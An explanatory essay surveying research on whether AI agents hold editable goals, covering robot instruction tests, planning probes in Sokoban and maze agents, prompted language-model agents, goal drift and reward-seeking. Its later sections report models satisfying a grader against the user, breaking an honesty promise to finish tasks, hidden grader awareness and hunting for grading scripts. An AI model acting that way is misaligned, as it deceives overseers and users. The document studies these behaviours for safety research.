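Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined which parts of an instruction affect π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recordings of LIBERO's Long tasks and altered the instructions in five ways: substituting synonyms, substituting more general words, reversing directions such as "left", naming objects not in the scene, or deleting the instruction.

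They then used a form of activation editing called *activation patching*. They ran the network on the original instruction and on the altered one, then reran the altered one with one layer's activations copied in from the original run. If this changed how well the predicted movement matched the recorded one, that layer carried information from the instruction that affected the movement. Each layer needed its own run, so they also used a faster gradient-based approximation.

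Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and missing instructions, and much less to instructions that named an absent object. In GR00T-N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. A robot that looks for whatever the instruction names should respond very differently to these two changes. But a robot that selects a trained behavior by finding the closest matching instruction could respond to them in the same way, if both altered instructions still resemble the original more than any other.

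This is weak evidence for a lookup, though, because the recordings show familiar scenes, where the robot may hardly need the object's name. Many of them probably also show the arm mid-movement, when the camera images are enough to predict the next few centimetres. The name matters more once objects move. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, hiding only the requested object's name from the image tokens reduced π0.5's reaches from 29 to 0.

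Wulff and Cangelosi point out that they compared every prediction with the original recorded movement, so their results show that words influence the movement but not that the models interpret the words correctly. The two patching methods agreed closely for GR00T-N1.7, where their results correlated at 0.95, but not for π0.5, where the correlation was only 0.09 and the methods gave opposite results for reversed directions.

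### Planning toward one kind of goal

The remaining agents have no separate goal input, so they provide only indirect evidence about what one does. They can show whether a trained network contains plans or goals and how far people can redirect them.

The best evidence of internal planning comes from agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agents learned by trial and error, without a built-in planner. Each layer of their network has a grid of activations that matches the squares of the board, and the network updates these grids several times before every move.

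Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off each square. These probes did far better than probes that used the board itself, so the network had computed information that was not obvious from the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths between boxes and targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before its first move.

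A probe can accurately detect information that the agent doesn't use. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used several probes to edit the agent's activations and checked whether its behavior changed to match.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1 score, out of 100) | Edits that changed behavior as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
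| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box the agent will move | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target it will fill | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The success rate for box directions rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried every alternative direction for a box and counted a success if any of them worked. Editing the next target, which is closest to what we would normally call a goal, hardly ever worked. This may be partly because the edits changed only one square and left contradictory information in the others.

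Even the successful edits changed the agent's route but not its goal. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, and edited the network to make the agent take the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent solved the level, putting every box on a target, by taking the longer route itself in 90–99% of cases and by pushing a box along a longer route in 56–81%. In the 2024 experiments, the agent usually made a better plan and followed it once the researchers stopped editing. We would expect this from an agent with an objective, since a worse plan gives it a reason to replan.

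Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism:

1. The network activates a few squares next to boxes and targets, in grids that each stand for one direction of movement.
2. Learned weights extend these activations square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative activations, which travel back along a path and erase its last steps, so that another path can form.
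4. Where paths conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the others.

The researchers tested this account by erasing what the network had stored from earlier steps. This reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6% when done in the 59 grids that hold paths, and by 10.5% when done in the other 37. Strengthening the weights that extend paths let the agent solve a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

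Editing the grids that hold the agent's next move controlled that move in about 99% of cases, while editing the planned paths of boxes worked in 86%. But editing the next move overrides only that single move, so a high success rate does not show that an edit has changed a goal.

The targets are part of the board, so anyone can change where the boxes should go by moving the targets. In that limited sense the board works as a goal input, and the agent works out how to reach whatever arrangement the targets show. But nobody can use the board to request a different kind of goal, such as leaving one target empty or lining the boxes up along a wall. The only kind of goal the agent has, putting boxes on targets, is already built into the weights that start paths at the targets.

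It's also unclear whether the agent compares complete plans. The 2024 study looked for an internal estimate of each plan's value, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the agent does not search explicitly. If that's right, Wentworth's proposal to retarget a network's search would be hard to apply, because there may be no separate criterion to replace.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

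An older study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), came closer to editing a target. It examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Three simple distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the two routes split, predicted the network's choice with 82% accuracy, compared with 71% for always guessing "cheese".

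The researchers found 11 grids of activations, out of 128 in one layer, that tracked the cheese. They replaced these activations with those from another maze. Where the routes split, the network's preferred move changed in 40% of mazes if the other maze's cheese was in a different place, and in 11% if it was in the same place.

They could also redirect the agent by raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations, as if there were cheese at the matching spot. This worked mainly for places near the usual route to the top right corner, and they could not send the agent to arbitrary squares. They measured success as the average probability, per step, of taking the direct path to the chosen square, which was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At a constant 0.647 per step, the agent would follow a ten-step path without a mistake only about 1.3% of the time. Moving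 the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

This is a form of retargeting, but the edit seems to change where the network represents the cheese more than what the agent pursues. For example, subtracting the change in activations caused by the presence of cheese often made the agent behave as if there were no cheese. Adding the same change had no effect on how often the agent went for the cheese. If it had made the agent go for the cheese more often, we might call it a control for motivation.

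If we trick a robot into seeing a red cup on the table, it may go to the table, but that doesn't mean we could make it fetch a book. Changing the maze agent's goal in that stronger sense would require making it seek something other than cheese or the corner.

### Transplanting weights in Craftax

In *Searching for Goals*, Bush later looked for editable goals in an agent with more varied tasks. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, where it gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. Many achievements depend on earlier ones; for example, the agent must collect wood before it can make a pickaxe. These dependencies seemed likely to encourage planning that could serve different goals.

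Bush trained probes on the agent's activations to predict what it would do next, such as which item it would gather or make. The probes were very accurate, but so were probes that used only the agent's observations. For example, if an agent has no wood and is standing next to a tree, it is easy to guess what it will collect. Using the probes to edit the activations also failed to make the agent pursue other goals.

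Bush concluded that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. The probes' equal accuracy alone can't establish this, because a network may well represent a goal that an observer could also guess from the screen. The failed edits make the conclusion more plausible, but the agent could still represent its goals in a form that simple probes miss.

Changing the weights worked much better. Bush retrained copies of the agent with rewards for a single task, such as killing cows or making torches, while discouraging large changes to the weights. He then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. With between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights replaced, the original agent did as well on the new task as the retrained copy.

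Further results suggest that these weights have a systematic role. Hunting zombies and hunting skeletons changed many of the same weights, as we would expect from tasks that need similar skills. When Bush transplanted the weights for two tasks at once, the agent generally pursued both.

But each transplant needed weights from an agent that had already trained on the new reward. The original agent had also been rewarded for the tasks, or they had helped it earn reward. The method therefore made familiar behaviors more likely, but gave no way to specify an arbitrary goal. Bush concluded that the agent has partly retargetable reflexes but no retargetable long-term reasoning. For example, the weights for gathering coal might strengthen a habit of mining coal whenever it appears, without any plan for finding it.

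### Alternating between two objectives

In another project, researchers tried to make a network develop a separate goal by repeatedly changing its reward. A small agent moved on a 4 × 4 grid with three keys and a moving obstacle. Picking up the purple key earned the most reward for 15 rounds of training, then the blue key did for the next 15, and so on.

At first, the agent needed more than 15 rounds to learn either task. Later, its average reward usually reached 0.90–0.95 by the end of each phase, out of a maximum of about 1. This happened with all ten random seeds, although some runs temporarily got worse. Something the agent learned in one phase must have helped it in the next.

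The researcher suspected that the network represented its goal separately, and planned to find and edit that representation so that the agent would collect a key of a new color. But the agent would also relearn quickly if it kept its skills for moving, avoiding the obstacle and recognizing keys, and changed only which color it approached. The agent had no input specifying which key to collect, and its performance on the other key fell during each phase. Its weights favored one key at a time. The experiment shows that training can quickly switch the agent between two goals, but the researcher had not yet tested switching it without training.

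### Does planning mean that people can set the goal?

A network can plan well even if people can't give it new goals. To plan, it must connect the present situation with some outcome. People can set its goal freely only if the same process also works for outcomes it never pursued in training. The Sokoban agent in the 2024 study trained on 900,000 levels, but the goal in every level was to push the boxes onto the targets. Training rewarded the agent for handling new arrangements of walls, boxes and targets, but never for pursuing a different goal.

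Sokoban is a poor test of Wentworth's idea that training favors a search process that accepts many goals, because an agent with one kind of goal would gain nothing from a more general planner. Craftax is a better test because it rewards many tasks, but the attempt to find an editable goal in a Craftax agent failed. That attempt covered only one small network, and a larger one with more varied training might give a different result.

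None of these studies combined the untrained-goal and blocked-route tests, which could show that an edit has changed an objective. Researchers would edit the network toward an outcome it never pursued in training, block the obvious route, and check whether the network plans another route before the agent moves.

A goal input also doesn't have to feed into a planner to be useful. The masking experiments on π0.5 did not test for planning, but they showed that the model's instruction can direct the arm to an object in a new place. *Searching for Goals* suggests that agents built on language models may be easier to retarget than the Craftax agent, because they may have learned from text about almost any goal people would want to give them.

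## Language-model agents given goals in a prompt

A prompt is the most widely used goal input. For example, someone types "find out why the login page crashes", and a language-model agent starts work. An overseer who reads the prompt needs to know whether it sets the outcome the agent works toward, and whether the agent has other aims.

### Prompts as pointers to familiar tasks

Large language models first learn by *pretraining*, in which they predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. In 2020, OpenAI showed that its model GPT-3 could do many tasks after reading a few worked examples in its prompt. A year later, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell argued that such examples often only help the model locate a task it already learned in pretraining. On this view, a few English sentences with French translations help the model identify the task as translation, which it could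 already do.

Sang Michael Xie and colleagues described this as statistical inference. The model estimates which of its learned tasks k the prompt belongs to, and answers accordingly:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | k, prompt) P(k | prompt), summed over all tasks k.

If the prompt leaves only one plausible task, the selector equation is close to correct. The prompt selects the task k, and pretraining has already determined how the model performs it.

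Experiments over the next two years supported this view more for small models than for large ones. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues gave models examples with random labels, such as a glowing film review marked "negative", and performance barely fell. The models apparently used the examples to recognize the task, not to learn which label went with which input. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues consistently reversed the labels. Small models mostly kept labeling reviews by their ordinary meaning, but large ones tended to follow the reversed rule, so a prompt could override what a model had learned in pretraining.

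Current agents can depart much further from familiar tasks, as GPT-6-Astra did when it controlled a robot without any robot training. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) tested more directly whether a model acts on the case in front of it or on habit. The model had to answer with one of six action codes, such as "veto" or "defer". One field in the prompt determined the right answer, and the rest was background. Jia tested two models on versions of the prompt that contained different parts of this material, with 120 trials per version for each model.

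| What the model received | Correct, gpt-5.4-mini | Correct, qwen3-max |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 100% |
| Only the decisive field | 100% | 100% |
| Only the background | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| The decisive field from a different case | 0.8% | 1.7% |

Adding an irrelevant suggestion to the prompt did not change the models' accuracy. But the decisive field contained the code for the required action, so the models only had to obey it. The experiment shows that this field controls behavior, but provides little evidence about whether a model can work out how to reach a stated outcome.

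When Jia inserted the field from a different case, gpt-5.4-mini followed it 95.8% of the time and qwen3-max 53.3%. A simple program that checked whether the field belonged to the current case reduced both rates to 3.3%. Following prompt text in this way makes the prompt an effective goal input, but it also lets text from the wrong source set the goal.

### Finding a way across a grid

Navigation is a better test, because the prompt can name a destination and leave the route to the agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on square grids with walls. At each step, the model read the whole grid as text, reasoned about it, and moved up, down, left or right. The 300 grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and in layout from open floors to mazes. The model attempted each grid ten times.

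Most of the agent's moves were optimal, but the share fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in mazes. The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, exchanged their rows and columns, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on any measure of performance. An agent that relied on a fixed habit, such as heading for the lower right corner, should have done worse on some of the altered grids.

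In further tests, the researchers added a key, which the agent picked up automatically when it reached the key's square. In one version, the agent needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal.

| Grid | Use of the key | Reached the goal | Took the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A door blocks the way | Necessary | 100% | 100% |
| The same grid without the door | None | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two equally short routes, with a key on one | None | 71.4% | 67.3% |

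With the door in place, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and went on to the goal in every run. Without the door, it still took the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. The 75% figure is limited evidence of a bias toward the key, because a step on a grid usually brings the agent either nearer to a given square or farther from it, so even an unbiased agent might step toward the key about half the time. Non-optimal moves were also rare, at 2.8% of all moves. The grids with two equally short routes give clearer evidence of a bias, since an unbiased agent should have passed the key in about half of its runs.

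*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* suggests that the model learned from text that finding a key usually means progress in a game, and does not always suppress this association. The agent therefore seems to pursue the prompted goal flexibly while retaining a habit from training. The prompt determines where the agent tries to go, and it can detour to the key when a door requires one, but the habit affects its route when the key is close or adds no steps. A more mundane possibility is that the agent's instructions, which explained what keys and doors do, may have hinted to it that the key mattered.

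On the grids with a single key and no door, an overseer who read the prompt would correctly predict the agent's destination in nearly every run but would sometimes get the path wrong. Placing the key at the end of a long dead end would test whether it is a competing objective. An agent that went there and ran out of time would be giving up the assigned goal for the key. On the two-route grids, the agent succeeded slightly more often without the key (75.5% of runs), but with about 100 runs of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance.

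### Mistakes that fit the agent's own map

Many of the agent's bad moves may have come from an inaccurate representation of the grid. To check this, the researchers trained probes to predict what was in each square from the model's activations. A small neural network did this with about 70% accuracy. On the 11 × 11 grids, it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The resulting maps were blurred. On average, the square rated most likely to be the goal was less than two steps from the real one, but many walls were missing or misplaced.

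The researchers then compared the agent's moves with the best moves on its decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map. This suggests that the agent made many of its errors while heading sensibly toward the goal but relying on an inaccurate map. Some of the matches must be accidental, though, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal.

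The activations also contained a rough plan. A probe predicted the model's next move with 41.5% accuracy before the model reasoned and 66.5% after. Longer plans were easier to read before the reasoning, when a probe predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The reasoning seems to replace a coarse overview with information about the next step.

The evidence that the model uses these maps is weak. When the researchers edited its activations to represent the agent or the goal in a different place, the agent's move changed only when they edited all the layers at once. Editing one layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. The maps may therefore be a by-product of the computation that chooses the move, with that computation spread across the network.

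### Separating goal-directedness from ability

An agent that fails to reach a goal may lack either the ability or the inclination. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed a way to separate them. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by

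GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score).

All three scores are averages. A value of 1 means the agent does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

Suppose an agent's task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and the agent would reach 18 cm if it measured the blocks as well as it can. If it actually reaches 17 cm, its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm it could have gained over random choice. A clumsier agent that could reach only 16.5 cm, and does, scores 1 even though its tower is lower.

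To estimate how a model would score if it used its full ability, Everitt and colleagues break a task into parts and test each part alone. In the tower task, the agent can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10% of the block's height. Averaging 16 readings of a 10 cm block reduces the typical error from 1 cm to 0.25 cm. The researchers asked each model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of this size for every block and always stacked the two that seemed tallest.

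In other tasks, the goal was two towers of nearly equal height. In one, the model was given the heights and only had to name an arrangement. In another, it also had to build the towers while 20% of its actions went wrong and Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. The hardest task combined building with measuring. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks.

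None of the models appeared to use its full abilities in the tasks that required measuring. Every model took far fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them. Conversation length did not explain the drop in performance.

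High ability and high goal-directedness also did not always go together in the building tasks. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than other models when it also had to decide what to build. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes in the larger task, but did about as well as their separate abilities predicted. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, so the measure seems to capture a fairly stable property of each model.

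All of these models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. The method should stay useful for longer, and it addresses the problem of the clumsy robot, whose failures are hard to interpret without knowing its skills. However, it assumes that a model sees how the parts of the larger task fit together, and a model that doesn't could do badly for that reason. Everitt and colleagues checked the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although in three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first idea for an arrangement might not be the best.

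A high score alone does not show that the prompt specifies an objective, because an agent trained to measure every block ten times and stack the tallest two could score 1 by following that routine. The score helps answer the question when the agent is tested on unfamiliar goals or changed scenes, where it needs a new method to make full use of its ability.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the measure covers only the goal in the prompt and the agent may be serving a different goal well. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and either aim would discourage a model from measuring the same block ten times. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

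### Drifting away from an assigned goal

A prompt may specify an objective at the start of a task and lose its influence later. In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents in a simulated stock market a goal in their initial instructions, then exposed them to pressure toward competing objectives. All the models drifted from their assigned goal to some degree. The best performer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional supporting software, followed its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

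Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text as the record of the task grew longer. This is plausible for a model trained to predict text, because its own earlier actions become part of its input. If those actions pursued profit, the most natural continuation is to keep pursuing it. The record then acts as a second goal input, which can outweigh an instruction from many pages earlier.

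A follow-up in 2026 found newer models largely robust in the same kind of market, but many of them drifted when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted and they could read the record of its actions. This matters for teams of agents that hand work to one another. The original instruction stays the same, so rereading it won't reveal the drift. An overseer would also have to read the record, or restate the goal from time to time and check whether the agent's behavior changes.

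### The prompt as evidence about something else

An agent can also follow a prompted goal steadily and skillfully because doing so serves another end. Under an objective specification, the agent maximizes E[ U_g(outcome) | s, a ], so the goal g determines what it values. Suppose an agent always values the same thing, such as a high score V from whatever process grades its work. It then maximizes

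E[ V | s, a, g ].

Here the agent conditions on the goal g instead of optimizing for it. It uses the instruction to predict what will score well, just as a student may read an essay question for clues about what the examiner wants.

Both agents do the same thing as long as the grader rewards carrying out the instruction. The second one can pursue goals it never saw in training, look for a target that someone has moved, and get around a blocked route, because it expects the grader to reward success in each case. It pursues an objective flexibly, but the prompt does not contain that objective. To tell the two agents apart, a tester has to keep the prompt the same and change what the agent expects the grader to reward.

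Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this with language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They use *grader* to mean any automated process that scores a model's outputs, and they call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that has merely acquired habits that earned reward does not count, because changing its beliefs about the grader would not change those habits.

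The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model decided to satisfy the grader. The researchers picked such examples by hand, so the examples show that this reasoning occurs but not how often. On tests designed to bring out this reasoning, two versions of the model explicitly discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts.

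### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The simplest experiment would state the grader's preferences in the prompt. OpenAI considers this unreliable because models can distrust such claims. Højmark and colleagues saw models recognize the conflict between user and grader as a test. One model chose the user's preference because it thought graders would reward this, so it was still seeking reward when it sided with the user.

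They changed the models' beliefs by further training instead. The method has four steps:

1. A language model writes thousands of articles, memos and other documents about a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader rewards one way of writing a list in code and users prefer another.
2. One copy of the tested model trains on these documents.
3. A second copy trains on documents in which the two preferences are reversed.
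4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers compare their choices.

The documents describe only what people or graders prefer, and never how AI models respond, because a model could imitate behavior described in them.

The two preferences have to conflict because a model may infer one from the other. If the grader rewards a certain style, a helpful model could reasonably infer that users like it too. In early experiments with documents about only one authority, models made this kind of inference even for far-fetched combinations of authorities. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a style, inferred that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style.

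The researchers score the result as a difference in log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

gap = logit(rate of a behavior when the grader favors it) − logit(rate when the grader opposes it).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three.

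In the most revealing test, a model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. In one fictional world, the grader rewarded task completion and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while in the other, these preferences were reversed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. Each rate comes from about 300 trials, and the log-odds gaps are calculated from the rounded rates.

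| Stage of training | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version kept or broke its promise depending largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. Its task and promise were the same in both cases, so nobody could have predicted its behavior from the prompt alone. The test resembles outcome devaluation in rats.

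The late version already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before reading any documents, so reading that the grader rewards completion did not make it less honest. Reading that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior a lot, as we would expect if the model already believed that graders mainly want finished tasks.

The trend also appeared in matters of style, where no choice is right or wrong. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, the leadership or a fictional European law. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and the leadership, the average preference changed comparatively little. Training had apparently made the models more sensitive to graders rather than to everything they read.

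Højmark and colleagues found a larger effect in a version of gpt-oss-120b trained on *reward hacking*, here meaning cheating on tests to earn reward. Switching the grader's preference changed its choices by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Training on one kind of cheating seems to have made the model more responsive to graders' preferences in general.

### How far the result extends

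The o3 versions in these experiments had no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend was also stronger in some tasks than in others. Some models rarely recalled the new beliefs during certain tasks, and the researchers cannot rule out that their documents favored one authority in a way they did not notice.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning did not make Olmo a reward-seeker. This one result does not undermine the o3 findings, but it shows that this type of training does not always lead to reward-seeking. The difference may come from the amount and variety of training, or from the model's ability to work out how people train it.

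Evidence from inside other models suggests that a model can seek reward without saying so. In Anthropic results cited by Højmark and colleagues, a monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, including episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers suppressed an internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training, so the representation had contributed to that reward. Companies have also reported deployed agents that went against their instructions, but these incidents were not controlled experiments, and a misunderstanding, a habit or a competing objective could explain many of them.

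The experiments do not show why a model sides with its grader. It may value approval for its own sake, or seek approval to protect some other goal, as in Carlsmith's example of a model that behaves well to gain power. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking because in both cases the model adjusts its behavior to its beliefs about the grader. Once the grader could no longer affect anything else the model cared about, only a model that valued approval for its own sake would still have a reason to seek it.

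Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the reasons to expect reward-seeking models also apply to a wider family of motivations. Reward is a simple target, and a model can aim at it without reasoning about how it would serve another purpose. Other targets that fit training well share these features. A model that pursued one of them might look like a reward-seeker in some tests and not in others, so ruling out reward-seeking does not show that the prompt contains the whole objective.

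### What varied training favors

Training can strengthen a trait that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such traits with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. If training makes attempt i more common by a factor w_i, and z_i is 1 when the attempt has the trait and 0 when it does not, then in the simplest case

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(w, z) / (average of w).

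Suppose half of an agent's attempts at programming tasks begin with a search for the grading script. These attempts earn more reward, so training makes them 1.2 times as common and the others 0.8 times as common. The covariance between searching and this factor is 0.1 and the average factor is 1, so the habit rises from 50% to 60% of attempts. It spreads because it is correlated with success, even though the reward did not depend on whether the agent looked for the script.

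Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research contributed to it. The variety of the training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

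Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates in a single environment. A trick that works only there can be strengthened 1,000 times, and so can a general habit of considering what the grader will reward. If the same 1,000 updates are spread evenly across 100 environments, each with its own trick, each trick can be strengthened only ten times, while the general habit can still be strengthened 1,000 times.

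*Physics of RL* develops the idea in a mathematical toy model, where enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at first. The required variety forms a roughly straight line when plotted against the initial frequency of this reasoning on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold drop in that frequency multiplies the required variety by a roughly constant factor. Real training is much messier, and the Olmo result suggests that the effect may be small or absent in practice.

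This complicates the lesson from XLand agents and robots, where varied training made the goal input more useful. Variety weakens narrow routines, but following the instruction and doing what the grader rewards are both strategies that work across environments. The count above doesn't show which one an agent will learn. Which one it learns depends on how common each strategy is at the start and how often the grader rewards something other than following the instruction.

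A reward-seeker is also harder to correct than a robot with a habit. When Chen and colleagues mirrored the scenes, the familiar movement failed and training could penalize it. No similar change works against reward-seeking, because the grader scores every training episode and a model that correctly predicts the grader will score well in all of them. Højmark and colleagues warn that if developers train against bad behavior they notice, the model may learn only that this behavior goes unrewarded in that setting. Better graders would bring the model's behavior closer to the goal in the prompt, at least where the model expects to be graded.
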